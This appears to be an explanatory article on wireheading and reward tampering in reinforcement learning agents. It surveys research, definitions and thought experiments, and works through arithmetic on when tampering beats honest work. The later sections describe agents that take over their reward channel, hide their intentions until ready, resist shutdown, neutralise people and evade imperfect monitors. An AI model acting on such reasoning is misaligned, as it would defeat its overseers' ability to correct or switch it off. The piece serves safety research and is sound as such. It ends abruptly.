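# Wireheading in AI agents: why very large rewards favour tampering, and what simulations show

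## What does wireheading mean for an AI agent?

Wireheading is when an AI agent takes control of its reward signal and stops doing the task its designers wanted the signal to encourage. For example, an office-cleaning robot that earns points for a tidy floor might write points straight into its own memory and leave the floor as it is. Many researchers call this reward tampering. In 2024, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, compared it to a person hacking their employer's payroll system to add a zero to their salary. Designers steer such agents largely through rewards, so an agent that sets its own reward becomes hard to steer.

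The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction, but the idea goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, described rats that worked to send current into parts of their own brains. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported rates of up to 7,000 pedal presses an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again, though rats with the electrode further forward in the brain slowed down, as if sated. In Larry Niven's stories, from 1969 on, a "wirehead" is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain in the same way, and most wireheads die of self-neglect. The analogy with machines is close because, as Hibbard (2013) pointed out in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the rat's action raises its reward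 directly, and so does the action of an artificial agent that tampers with its own reward signal.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent here is any system that picks actions one after another, such as a game-playing program, a robot, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes, and reinforcement learning means finding a policy that yields a lot of reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance.

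Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use a toy world that makes this concrete. An agent walks around a small grid and pushes rocks and diamonds, and some of the squares form a goal area. The state is the position of everything on the grid. At every step the agent receives

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

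A single step's reward matters little on its own. What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets one diamond into the goal area straight away. It then receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, so its return is 1/(1 − γ) = 10. If the first reward comes only at the third step, the return falls to 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. With γ at 0.99, the return is 100 without the delay and about 98 with it. A discount factor close to 1 therefore makes the agent patient, which is important for wireheading because the payoff may come late and then last a very long time. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is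 the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

An agent can arrive at a good policy by planning or by trial and error. A planning agent uses a model of its world to predict the return from each course of action, then takes the one with the highest. A trial-and-error learner has no such model and shifts its policy towards actions that brought reward. Q-learning, for example, keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. A planner whose model covers its own reward machinery can predict, without ever having tampered, that tampering would increase its reward, whereas a trial-and-error learner must happen to tamper during training before training can reinforce the habit. With enough experience the learner may reach the same policy as the planner, at least in simple worlds. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues note in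 *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) that the plainest form of Q-learning eventually converges on the policy that maximises the reward it observes.

### The path of a reward

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that in a physical machine something has to compute the reward, whether a sensor or a set of transistors. Textbook diagrams leave out this step and draw the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent.

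Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot as their running example. Suppose it has just wiped up some spilled coffee. A camera turns light from the floor into an array of numbers. A program called the reward function counts the messes in the array and returns a score, now one point higher than before. The computer stores the score in memory, where the training algorithm reads it and adjusts the policy to make the robot's recent actions more likely. People are often involved too, because a program that recognises "clean" is hard to write by hand. Designers may instead train one on human ratings and keep correcting it as the robot works.

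All of this machinery, including the ratings, makes up the reward process. The training update at the end uses only the number in memory, so whether any coffee was removed from the floor affects the update only if the earlier steps work as the designers assumed. The literature therefore distinguishes the observed reward, which is the number the training update receives, from the true reward, which is the number the designers would assign if they could see the whole situation.

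An agent could interfere with any part of the process that produces its reward. Everitt and Hutter's 2021 paper groups tampering by which part the agent interferes with, in order to match each kind with an agent design that removes the incentive for it.

| What the agent interferes with | Example | Name in the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The data that go into the reward function | A self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving | Input tampering |
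| The reward function's code, or the number it puts out | An agent playing Super Mario exploits a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and sets the score directly | Reward function tampering of the sort "sometimes called wireheading" |
| The feedback or updates that shape the reward function | An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs one of its own, after which the reward is always at its maximum | Feedback tampering, also a form of reward function tampering |

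The Mario bug is real, though the paper doesn't describe an agent that found it. The car and the forged update are hypothetical. Everitt and colleagues' only example of a system already in use is conditional. They say that if social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to collect more "likes", as some have suggested, and if their task is to serve useful content, they are already tampering with their reward process.

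Designers rely on certain conditions under which they expect the working reward function to match the one they intend. The paper defines tampering as influencing the reward function by making one of those conditions fail. This distinguishes tampering from the changes designers routinely make to reward functions, often through the agent's own interactions with them. A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid illustrates this. One tile holds the reward for a rock and another holds the reward for a diamond. When the agent steps on either tile, that tile's value flips between −1 and +1. When the agent walks over the user's square, the values are set to what the user wants, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the two values are reversed.

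The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the two tiles. Passing the user changes the reward function, but that is the correction the designers had in mind, so it is fine. Dodging the user counts as tampering even though the agent then alters nothing at all. The policy with the highest observed return sets both tiles to +1 and then collects everything, rocks included. (This is a result about the optimal policy, which one can work out on paper. It doesn't tell us what a given learning algorithm would find.)

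Some changes to inputs must be allowed too, since a robot changes its camera's picture whenever it turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent changes the relation between the task-relevant facts and the data that represent them more than the designers meant to allow. In a third version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, then walk to the goal area and collect reward for diamonds that don't exist. If the agent and the reward function share one camera, the agent has a reason to avoid this, because filling its view with fakes also hides information it may need. It no longer has that reason if the reward function uses a separate camera.

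An agent can wirehead only if its actions can affect the process that produces its reward. A chess program that can only make legal moves can't tamper with the variable that records who won, however good it gets. But a robot in the same building as the computer that scores it might be able to tamper with that computer.

### Gaming the reward without touching it

An agent can also collect reward it hasn't earned while every part of the reward process works as built. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known example, an agent that learned to play the racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after being knocked over, and it circled there in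 a wide loop, timing its turns to hit each target as it reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The game awarded the points its programmers had assigned to each target, and the counter added them correctly. The designers' mistake was to assume that points would be a good proxy for winning the race. Researchers call the boat's behaviour reward gaming or specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A boat that tampered would have found a way to write to the score counter, and it could then have stopped steering.

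Gaming and wireheading need different fixes. For the circling boat, it helps to change the scoring so that the lagoon earns fewer points than the finish line. A better scoring rule doesn't help against an agent that overwrites the counter, because the agent can overwrite the new score just as easily. Africa and Ting (2026) make the same distinction in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*. They call for a better specification of the reward to address gaming, and for systems in which the agent does not control the reward signal, and cannot gain control of it, to address wireheading. I expect the amount of reward available to differ between the two as well.

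 Three targets in a lagoon pay only so much per lap, whereas a hijacked counter can show any number that fits in it.

For some purposes the distinction drops out. The 2017 paper on corrupted rewards puts the boat, a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel under one heading, reward corruption. Its model adds a single ingredient to the Markov decision process, a corruption function C that turns the true reward in each state s into the observed one:

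observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s)).

In an ordinary state, C leaves the reward unchanged. In the shower, it turns every true reward into an observed reward of 1, the maximum. For the boat, it turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward all the way round the lagoon. Random sensor noise averages out over many visits to a state, but this corruption doesn't, because it distorts the reward in a given state the same way every time.

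### Where the definitions part company

Everyone agrees that an agent that overwrites its own score is wireheading, but definitions differ beyond that case. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues described wireheading as an agent that "hijacks its reward channel and gives itself maximum reward", and listed the robot in the shower separately, as a sensory error. Amodei and colleagues use the term for an agent that tampers with the physical implementation of its reward to assign itself high reward "by fiat", such as a board-game player that interferes with the sensor that counts the score. They treat wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which means getting reward in unintended ways.

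Africa and Ting likewise treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but they define it by how an action affects the agent's observations. In their formal version, an action is "task-focused" if it affects those observations only by changing the state of the world. Wireheading means choosing an action that alters the observations in some other way. The 2021 taxonomy instead uses the word for tampering with the reward function's code or output, and has a different name for tampering with observations.

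Whether interfering with a camera's view counts as wireheading depends on the definition. Amodei and colleagues describe a hypothetical cleaning robot that shuts its eyes to avoid seeing any mess. They class this as a problem of goals the agent can only partly observe, separate from wireheading. In a comparable case from an actual experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. Krakovna and colleagues count this as specification gaming and discuss reward tampering separately. Africa and Ting call it reward hacking, in contrast to wireheading. Their formal test supports this classification, since the hand's position is part of the state and the camera shows that state accurately.

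But a photograph of a clean floor, held in front of the lens, passes the same test, because the photograph is also part of the state and the camera records it accurately. Everitt and colleagues noticed this difficulty, so they defined input tampering by the facts that matter for the task (is the floor clean?) rather than by the full state of the world. Under their definition, using the photograph is input tampering. They add that input tampering is also a kind of gaming, because an intact reward function has received misleading data, so the two categories overlap.

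Researchers also disagree about how to classify influence over human raters. Amodei and colleagues include it under wireheading and find it especially worrying, because an agent whose reward passes through a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The 2021 paper treats influence over human feedback as a separate category alongside wireheading. Krakovna and colleagues call it reward tampering when a traffic system nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach, since the objective is physically stored in the users' preferences. They also acknowledge that there is no clear line between satisfying those preferences and influencing them. These classifications suggest a rough rule that fooling a rater usually counts as gaming, while changing or coercing one counts as tampering.

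Researchers still don't use the term consistently. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) uses wireheading and reward tampering as two names for direct manipulation of the reward channel. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists them as separate categories, defining tampering as "direct interference with reward mechanisms" and wireheading as "modifying own reward processing", though it is hard to think of a case of wireheading in this sense that wouldn't also be tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking differently, into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and calls the boundary between them "necessarily fuzzy".

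Some of the fuzziness may be unavoidable. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* that the term only has meaning relative to what people want from the system. Suppose an AI has the task of raising atmospheric pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. Building a tiny dome around each barometer and pumping in air looks like wireheading, while building one dome around the whole Earth looks like a way of doing the job, and no obvious dome size separates the two. Armstrong's later *Defining AI wireheading* proposes a definition that still depends on what people want. They want to optimise some property of the world, which a measuring system estimates, and the AI wireheads if it takes control of the measuring system instead of optimising the property. If people want the score itself, as they might in a contest between two programs,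 taking control of the scoreboard is good play and not wireheading.

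## Why would tampering be the best plan for a reward maximiser?

A reward maximiser chooses whatever actions it expects to bring the most reward. Whether training produces such agents is disputed, but theorists start from them because their behaviour follows from the definition. *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from advanced AI, argued before 2011 that an ideal reinforcement learner would find ways to control its reward channel. Its users could then no longer train it through that channel. Later authors worked out what such an agent would need to know before it could take control, and what it would do afterwards.

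### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives the agent a simple way to tamper with its observations, which all pass through a "delusion box" before reaching it. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The initial program leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that outputs the same thing whatever happens in the world.

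Ring and Orseau's agents are all versions of AIXI, an idealised mathematical agent that considers every computable world consistent with its past observations and picks the action with the highest expected score. No computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent would do if its intelligence were not a limit. The versions differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

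| Agent | What it scores | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward, from 0 to 1, that arrives with each observation | Yes | The box can deliver a reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | One point, once, when its observations satisfy the goal, with less credit for later success | Yes | Faking the observations takes fewer steps than achieving the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | One point for each observation it predicts correctly | Yes | The box can deliver a perfectly predictable sequence |
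| Knowledge-seeking | How far its observations narrow down which world it is in | Not consistently | The box's output comes from the agent's own program, so it carries no news of the world |

For the reward-seeking agent, let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is one and it leaves it alone. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

expected reward from using the box: at least P × 1

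expected reward from not using it: at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The second line favours honest work, because it assumes a perfect reward in any world without a box. Even so, using the box is better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is about 67 percent if the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step from honest work, and about 91 percent if it expects 0.9. Both figures are upper limits because of the perfect-reward assumption. The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its score halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes one step and real success takes ten, any probability above 1 in 512 is enough to make faking the better plan.

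Ring and Orseau concluded that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it is the only one of the four that has to keep observing the real world. But an agent could also avoid the box by having goals about the world itself. Tomasik (2014) imagines an agent deciding whether to rewrite the code that reports its reward so that it always shows the maximum. Rewriting is the best plan if the agent judges it by what the code will report afterwards, but it looks terrible if the agent judges it by its present beliefs and values, because the agent would stop working on the things it currently values. Tomasik calls this argument speculative, and mentions having heard of actual AIs that wireheaded themselves. Hibbard, replying to Ring and Orseau, also proposed defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world.

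These are proposals for building something other than a reward maximiser. They don't refute Ring and Orseau's result about the reward-seeking agent, but they do limit how widely it applies, because an intelligent agent is led to the box only if it is scoring something that the box can fake.

### A perfect reward and a piece of paper

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that it has a delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) instead start with an agent that doesn't yet know what its reward depends on.

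One thought experiment uses a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, measuring how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right, so if the agent tampers, a badly chosen reward isn't the cause. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the program's reading as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

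At least two hypotheses fit that experience. The reward might equal the number on the box, or it might equal the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, but "box hypothesis" and "camera hypothesis" are easier to keep apart. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses explain every reward so far.

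The agent can test whether its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Suppose it holds a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The reward should be 0.6 under the box hypothesis and 1 under the camera hypothesis. The agent receives 1, which rules out the box hypothesis, so it should maximise the number the camera sees.

The outcome of this experiment was certain because the reward travels through the camera. Similarly, when people send a reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and, as Cohen and colleagues put it, "no observation can refute that". Any observation that separates the intended source of satisfaction from the sending of the reward counts against the intended reading. Better rewards don't help, since the magic box already gives perfect ones.

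The argument needs several assumptions, and Cohen sets them out in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay he wrote for a prize competition. Put more simply than in the original, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning something new, and to act rationally on that understanding.
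3. It is unlikely to start with a large bias against the camera hypothesis and in favour of the box hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little, whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody could find a theoretical argument that some achievement is impossible, then an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

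Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent pursues the number the camera records. Assumptions 5 and 6 are about power, and they affect what the agent does to keep that number high.

### Would the agent ask where its reward comes from?

Some critics reject the first assumption because an agent might collect a great deal of reward without ever considering reward itself. A chess program can do this just by trying to win. Cohen accepts this for chess but points to an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds of each game to learn what raises the score and the later rounds to raise it. He argues that many valuable real-world tasks also require an agent to learn what counts as success while doing them.

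The reply works for tasks like these, but it is weaker as a claim about everything else the agent does, since an agent could investigate the score in a new game and still pursue a familiar task for its own sake. Cohen answers that an agent with such a successful strategy should at least consider using it elsewhere, and would find it effective there too. That is partly a prediction about what training does, which reasoning about ideal agents can't settle.

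The second assumption, about rational learning, depends on how far ahead the agent plans. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives an example in which testing two hypotheses is pointless because one is a billion times more likely than the other and the agent cares only about its next five rewards. Testing makes sense when the hypotheses are comparably likely, the test takes little effort and many rewards remain.

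Developers could build agents that don't plan this way. Cohen agrees, and has designed one himself, a deliberately pessimistic agent. But he argues that such designs take special effort, while ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is likely to produce agents that can determine when a fact is worth finding out. Developers also have commercial reasons to want long-term planning. The argument doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, so they appear again among the proposed remedies.

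### Could the agent simply assume the intended goal?

The third assumption looks like the most fragile of the six, and Cohen gives a case where it fails. In his example, an agent has only ever seen chessboards. The hypothesis "the world is a chessboard, and winning brings reward" is short. The alternative hypothesis has to include the Earth, a computer on it that simulates chess, and a memory cell in that computer that records who won. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses would give the alternative so little weight that testing it would never be worthwhile.

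Cohen replies that useful agents won't operate in such small worlds. An agent that does economically valuable work has to understand computers, cameras and people anyway, so the camera hypothesis needs hardly any extra description. Some toy problems have real uses, such as predicting how proteins fold, and at present humans choose these problems and give them to narrow systems. A very advanced agent could find such problems itself, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one. Cohen also compares a strong bias against the camera hypothesis to dogmatism. An agent that dismissed reasonable ideas without evidence would probably dismiss many of them, which would make it less capable.

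One of the podcast's hosts suggested teaching the agent the difference by putting the paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. But the agent has to receive that message somehow, for instance through a button. The camera hypothesis then becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button", which fits the data as well as before but is a little more complicated. Cohen concedes that enough changes like this might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent ever to take seriously, and he would like other researchers to find out.

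His replies show that the camera hypothesis needn't be hard for an agent to represent, but not that a trained agent would start out seriously considering both hypotheses. That depends on what its training has built in. The comparison with dogmatism doesn't resolve the question, because a person can be open-minded about almost everything and still never seriously wonder whether the point of their job is the payslip.

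### Is there always a cheap test?

The chess program is a problem for the fourth assumption too. It has perhaps twenty moves to choose from at any time, and it is hard to see how any of them could reveal whether reward comes from winning or from a memory cell. Cohen thinks agents in richer settings are different. He doubts that human operators have "the power and brilliance" to ensure that an extremely capable agent could search through everything it can do and find no test that sacrifices little reward. However, an agent that runs a test by holding up a sheet of paper while people are watching may be caught and lose all its later rewards, so the amount of reward a test puts at risk depends partly on how closely people supervise the agent.

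In the same essay, Cohen admits that he had left out an assumption: the agent must be able to test the two hypotheses, and some agents can't. Imagine one that stops receiving rewards after training, knows this, and acts to maximise the rewards it would have received. The two hypotheses then predict the same future observations. The agent's best plan is to serve both, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. It would tamper by putting a 1 in front of the camera and guarding it, but it would also work to raise the number on the box by making the world better, as its designers wanted. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, neither aim completely outweighs the other.

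Cohen put numbers on these doubts, deliberately leaning towards optimism. He gave a 40 percent chance that the assumption about rational learning fails for at least 40 percent of extremely advanced agents, a 25 percent chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35 percent of them, and a 30 percent chance that the assumption that agents give up little by testing fails for at least 30 percent. But he gave only a 10 percent chance that every dangerous agent violates at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show that he expected many exceptions and was worried about the remaining agents.

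### Tampering as the correct lesson

In the magic-box story, the agent uses an experiment to learn what its reward depends on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an agent could learn the same thing by understanding how its own training works.

They compare the agent to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hands without doing the tricks. An AI in training gets a high reward when it satisfies a request, and a simple agent may learn only to associate the two. An agent that knows how reinforcement learning works on its computer could also notice that a high value went into a particular memory location each time it succeeded. If it had access to that location, it could write the value itself.

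Even if people watched the agent too closely during training for it to tamper, it could reinterpret its old rewards later, once it had a chance to tamper. Bengio and colleagues call this the "uniquely correct" way for the AI to generalise. They also describe tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the AI has learned a goal its designers didn't intend. The two descriptions are compatible because tampering is the policy that brings in the most observed reward, even though it isn't what the designers were trying to teach.

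The word "uniquely" is harder to defend. The training procedure does read the memory location, and knowledge of computing is enough to work that out. But past data equally support the intended goal as the one to pursue once rewards have stopped, and in Cohen's own analysis, an agent that can't run a test pursues both. The claim holds for an agent that already aims to maximise the number it receives. Bengio and colleagues have this kind of agent in mind when they describe tampering as the rational solution for one that "takes reward maximization seriously".

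### Keeping the reward

An agent that has set its own reward to the maximum could still cause harm. Unlike Niven's wireheads, a long-term reward maximiser has a reason to look after itself, because it would lose all its future reward if it stopped running.

Ring and Orseau made this point formally. In the second half of their paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. In the simplest case, the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. An agent with its code intact can use the box to receive 1 at every step. The reward is then 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best policy for collecting reward is also the best policy for surviving. The box needs to overwrite only the reward, so the agent can still observe the world and watch for threats.

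The podcast's hosts asked Cohen whether the agent would really take over the world, since changing one memory cell seems easier. Cohen replied that changing the cell is not enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off the next day. The agent would also have to stop anyone from changing the cell back. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) contains an earlier version of this reasoning, in which an agent that had neutralised every intelligent threat to it, meaning people, could give itself maximal reward from then on. Bengio and colleagues add that the agent would have a reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan. Until then, it might keep doing its job well to avoid suspicion.

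Even then, the agent would have a reason to use more energy. In a summary for The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues wrote that more energy can always reduce the risk that something damages the camera, whether asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". In the interview, Cohen said that an agent would act to raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from 0.999999 to 0.9999999. The agent's goal doesn't penalise energy use, and people need some of that energy to grow food.

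This argument relies on assumptions about power. The assumption that an advanced agent beats a less capable one is close to true by definition, because Cohen is discussing only AI capable enough to take over the world. He does not claim that human-level AI could do so, or predict when more capable systems will arrive. He thinks other AIs could not stand guard if they were also long-term reward maximisers, since the most advanced agent could offer them maximal reward for ever in return for staying out of the way. He also thinks that setting two agents directly against each other would be unstable, and compares it to two people shooting basketballs at one hoop from opposite sides while everyone else hopes that the balls collide every time. His answer leaves open whether guards of some other design would do better.

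### How long the reward lasts

The agent never receives an enormous single reward in this argument. In the magic-box example and in Ring and Orseau's model, no reward can be higher than 1, and honest work may already earn close to that. Bengio and colleagues explain that tampering could bring "much higher rewards" because the agent would get the maximum at every time step, for ever, and not just when it satisfied a request.

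Whether tampering is the better plan can depend on how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. Suppose honest work gives a reward of 0.8 per step. Tampering takes 100 steps of preparation that give no reward, then certainly succeeds and gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. With a discount factor of 0.999, honest work has a return of 800 and tampering about 905. With a discount factor of 0.99, honest work has a return of 80 and tampering about 37.

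If the agent can keep earning 0.8 while it prepares, as in the deceptive scenario, tampering earns more with either discount factor, by 981 to 800 at 0.999 and by 87 to 80 at 0.99. At 0.99, a modest risk of being caught and shut down could cancel the advantage. Discounting also weakens the case for guarding the camera against asteroids. At 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of one received now, so an agent that acts once a second would give almost no weight to tomorrow's rewards.

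The incentive to tamper also depends on the gap between honest reward and the maximum. If honest work already earned the maximum of 1 at every step, tampering could make the reward more secure but not larger. Likewise, in Ring and Orseau's formula, the probability required before the agent must use the box approaches 1 as r̄ does.

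## How small a chance of success is enough when the reward is very large?

An attempt to tamper can fail. The memory that holds the reward may turn out to be read-only, or someone may notice what is going on and switch the agent off. To decide whether an attempt is worthwhile, a reward maximiser has to compare three returns. H is the return of the honest policy, meaning the best policy that does the task and never tampers. T is the return if the agent tampers successfully, and F is the return if it tries and fails. If p is the chance of success, then

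expected return from an attempt = pT + (1 − p)F.

The attempt is the better plan when this exceeds H. As long as T is greater than F, a little rearranging gives

p > (H − F)/(T − F).

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability. Its numerator is what the agent loses by failing, and its denominator is how much better succeeding is than failing. If T grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to roughly a tenth of its value.

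The table shows five cases with a discount factor of 0.99, so a steady reward of 1 per step has a return of 100.

| Honest reward per step | Reward per step after tampering | Result of failure | H | T | F | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | No more reward | 100 | 100 million | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | One step's reward lost | 100 | 100 million | 99 | About 1 in 100 million |
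| 1 | 1,000,000 | A penalty | 100 | 100 million | −1,000 | About 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 (the cap) | No more reward | 90 | 100 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 1 (the cap) | No more reward | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the first case, an agent with a two-in-a-million chance of success should try, even though it will almost certainly end up with nothing and its designers will lose a working agent. In the second case, an agent that fails misses only one reward of 1 and then goes back to work, which leaves it with 0.99 × 100 = 99.

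A cap on reward also does less to deter tampering when a failed attempt loses the agent little reward. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step, the cap is 1, and an attempt takes one step without reward, whether or not it succeeds. Then H is 90, T is 99 and F is 89.1, so tampering has the higher expected return if its chance of success is above only 1 in 11.

The agent has to estimate p before it acts. A planner can do this, whereas a trial-and-error learner may never come across a success that rare. But with a threshold of one in a million, a small overestimate can lead a planner to try a hopeless scheme. If it puts the scheme's chance of success at one in a hundred thousand, its estimate is ten times the threshold. A planner that compares many schemes and picks the most promising will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated.

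### Penalties for failure

In the third case, the penalty leaves the agent with a loss ten times what it could have earned honestly, yet the threshold is still only about 1 in 90,000. Raising it to 50 percent would take an F of about −100 million, a penalty about as large as the reward for successful tampering. Much smaller penalties work when rewards are capped. If honest work earns 0.9 and no reward can exceed 1, a loss ten times the honest earnings raises the threshold from 90 percent to 99 percent.

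Similar arithmetic applies when an agent breaks a rule to finish its task. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that get a positive reward for completing a mission and a negative one when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. An agent does better by breaking the rule when its expected reward for doing so, after penalties, is higher than for complying.

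Suppose the mission is worth 1, and the agent completes it 90 percent of the time if it breaks the rule but only 40 percent of the time if it complies. Breaking the rule then gains 0.5 on average before penalties. If the monitor catches half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 1 to cancel this gain. If it catches only one in twenty, the penalty has to be more than 10. False alarms raise the required penalty further, because they also penalise runs in which the agent complies. With a 5 percent detection rate and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, only the difference of 3 percentage points deters the agent, and the penalty has to be about 17.

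Baum argues that when breaking safety rules increases expected reward, training can favour treating those rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people intended. A better monitor can help by reducing that expected reward, but on Baum's account it doesn't resolve the underlying problem.

Results from training point the same way. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) measured the average size of the monitor's penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 training steps, before any hacking had emerged. Larger relative penalties were associated with less reward hacking (correlation −0.65), and light, infrequent penalties didn't reduce it at all. These results concern reward hacking in general, but an agent that takes over its reward channel can also erase any penalty that would arrive through that channel. Penalties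 therefore mostly affect F and do little to reduce T.

### A large number or a long time

T can be large because the reward at each step is large, or because it goes on for a long time.

Amodei and colleagues give an example of the first kind. An agent discovers a buffer overflow in its reward function, a bug that lets data run past the memory set aside for it and overwrite whatever is stored next to it. The agent can use this to get extremely high reward. The researchers point out that, to the agent, the overflow is simply part of how its environment works rather than a bug.

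The maximum reward depends on how the computer stores it. A signed 32-bit integer can be as large as about 2.1 billion. If honest work earns 1 per step and failure ends all reward, the threshold chance of success is about 1 in 2.1 billion. The usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers goes up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, which makes the threshold too small for any agent to estimate meaningfully.

Making an agent more patient does not by itself lower the threshold, because honest work can also go on earning reward. In the fourth case in the table, the threshold is 0.9 whether the discount factor is 0.99 or 0.999999, since a higher discount factor multiplies H and T by the same amount. The threshold falls only if tampering makes the reward last longer than honest work would.

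Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step, and its operators plan to switch it off after ten more steps. If it tampers successfully, it keeps itself running and receives 1 per step for ever. If it fails, it receives nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, H is about 9.6 and T is 100, so the threshold is just under 10 percent. With a discount factor of 0.999999, H is about 10 and T is a million, so the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, even though no single reward exceeds 1.

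This is one way to understand a remark by Amodei and colleagues that designers might need to cap total reward rather than reward per step. With a cap of 10 on the total, this agent would gain almost nothing by staying on. An agent that had reached the cap would also have no reason to do any more work.

Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* discusses the Simpleton Gambit, a deal named by Ring and Orseau that depends on time in the same way. The agent gets the maximum utility (a measure of how good an outcome is for it) from now on, but becomes a simpleton that always takes the same action. One of Heinisch's agents counts whatever value its utility function gives at each future step, even if that function has changed by then. It accepts the deal if the future gain outweighs the loss as the agent currently measures it.

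Suppose the loss is 50 and the gain is 0.2 per step. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds the loss if more than 250 steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, it never does, because a gain of 0.2 per step for ever is worth only 20.

### Trying again, or waiting

An agent that survives failure can try again. If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

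1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and 99 percent after about 4,600. Similarly, if a million copies of an agent each make one independent attempt with a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

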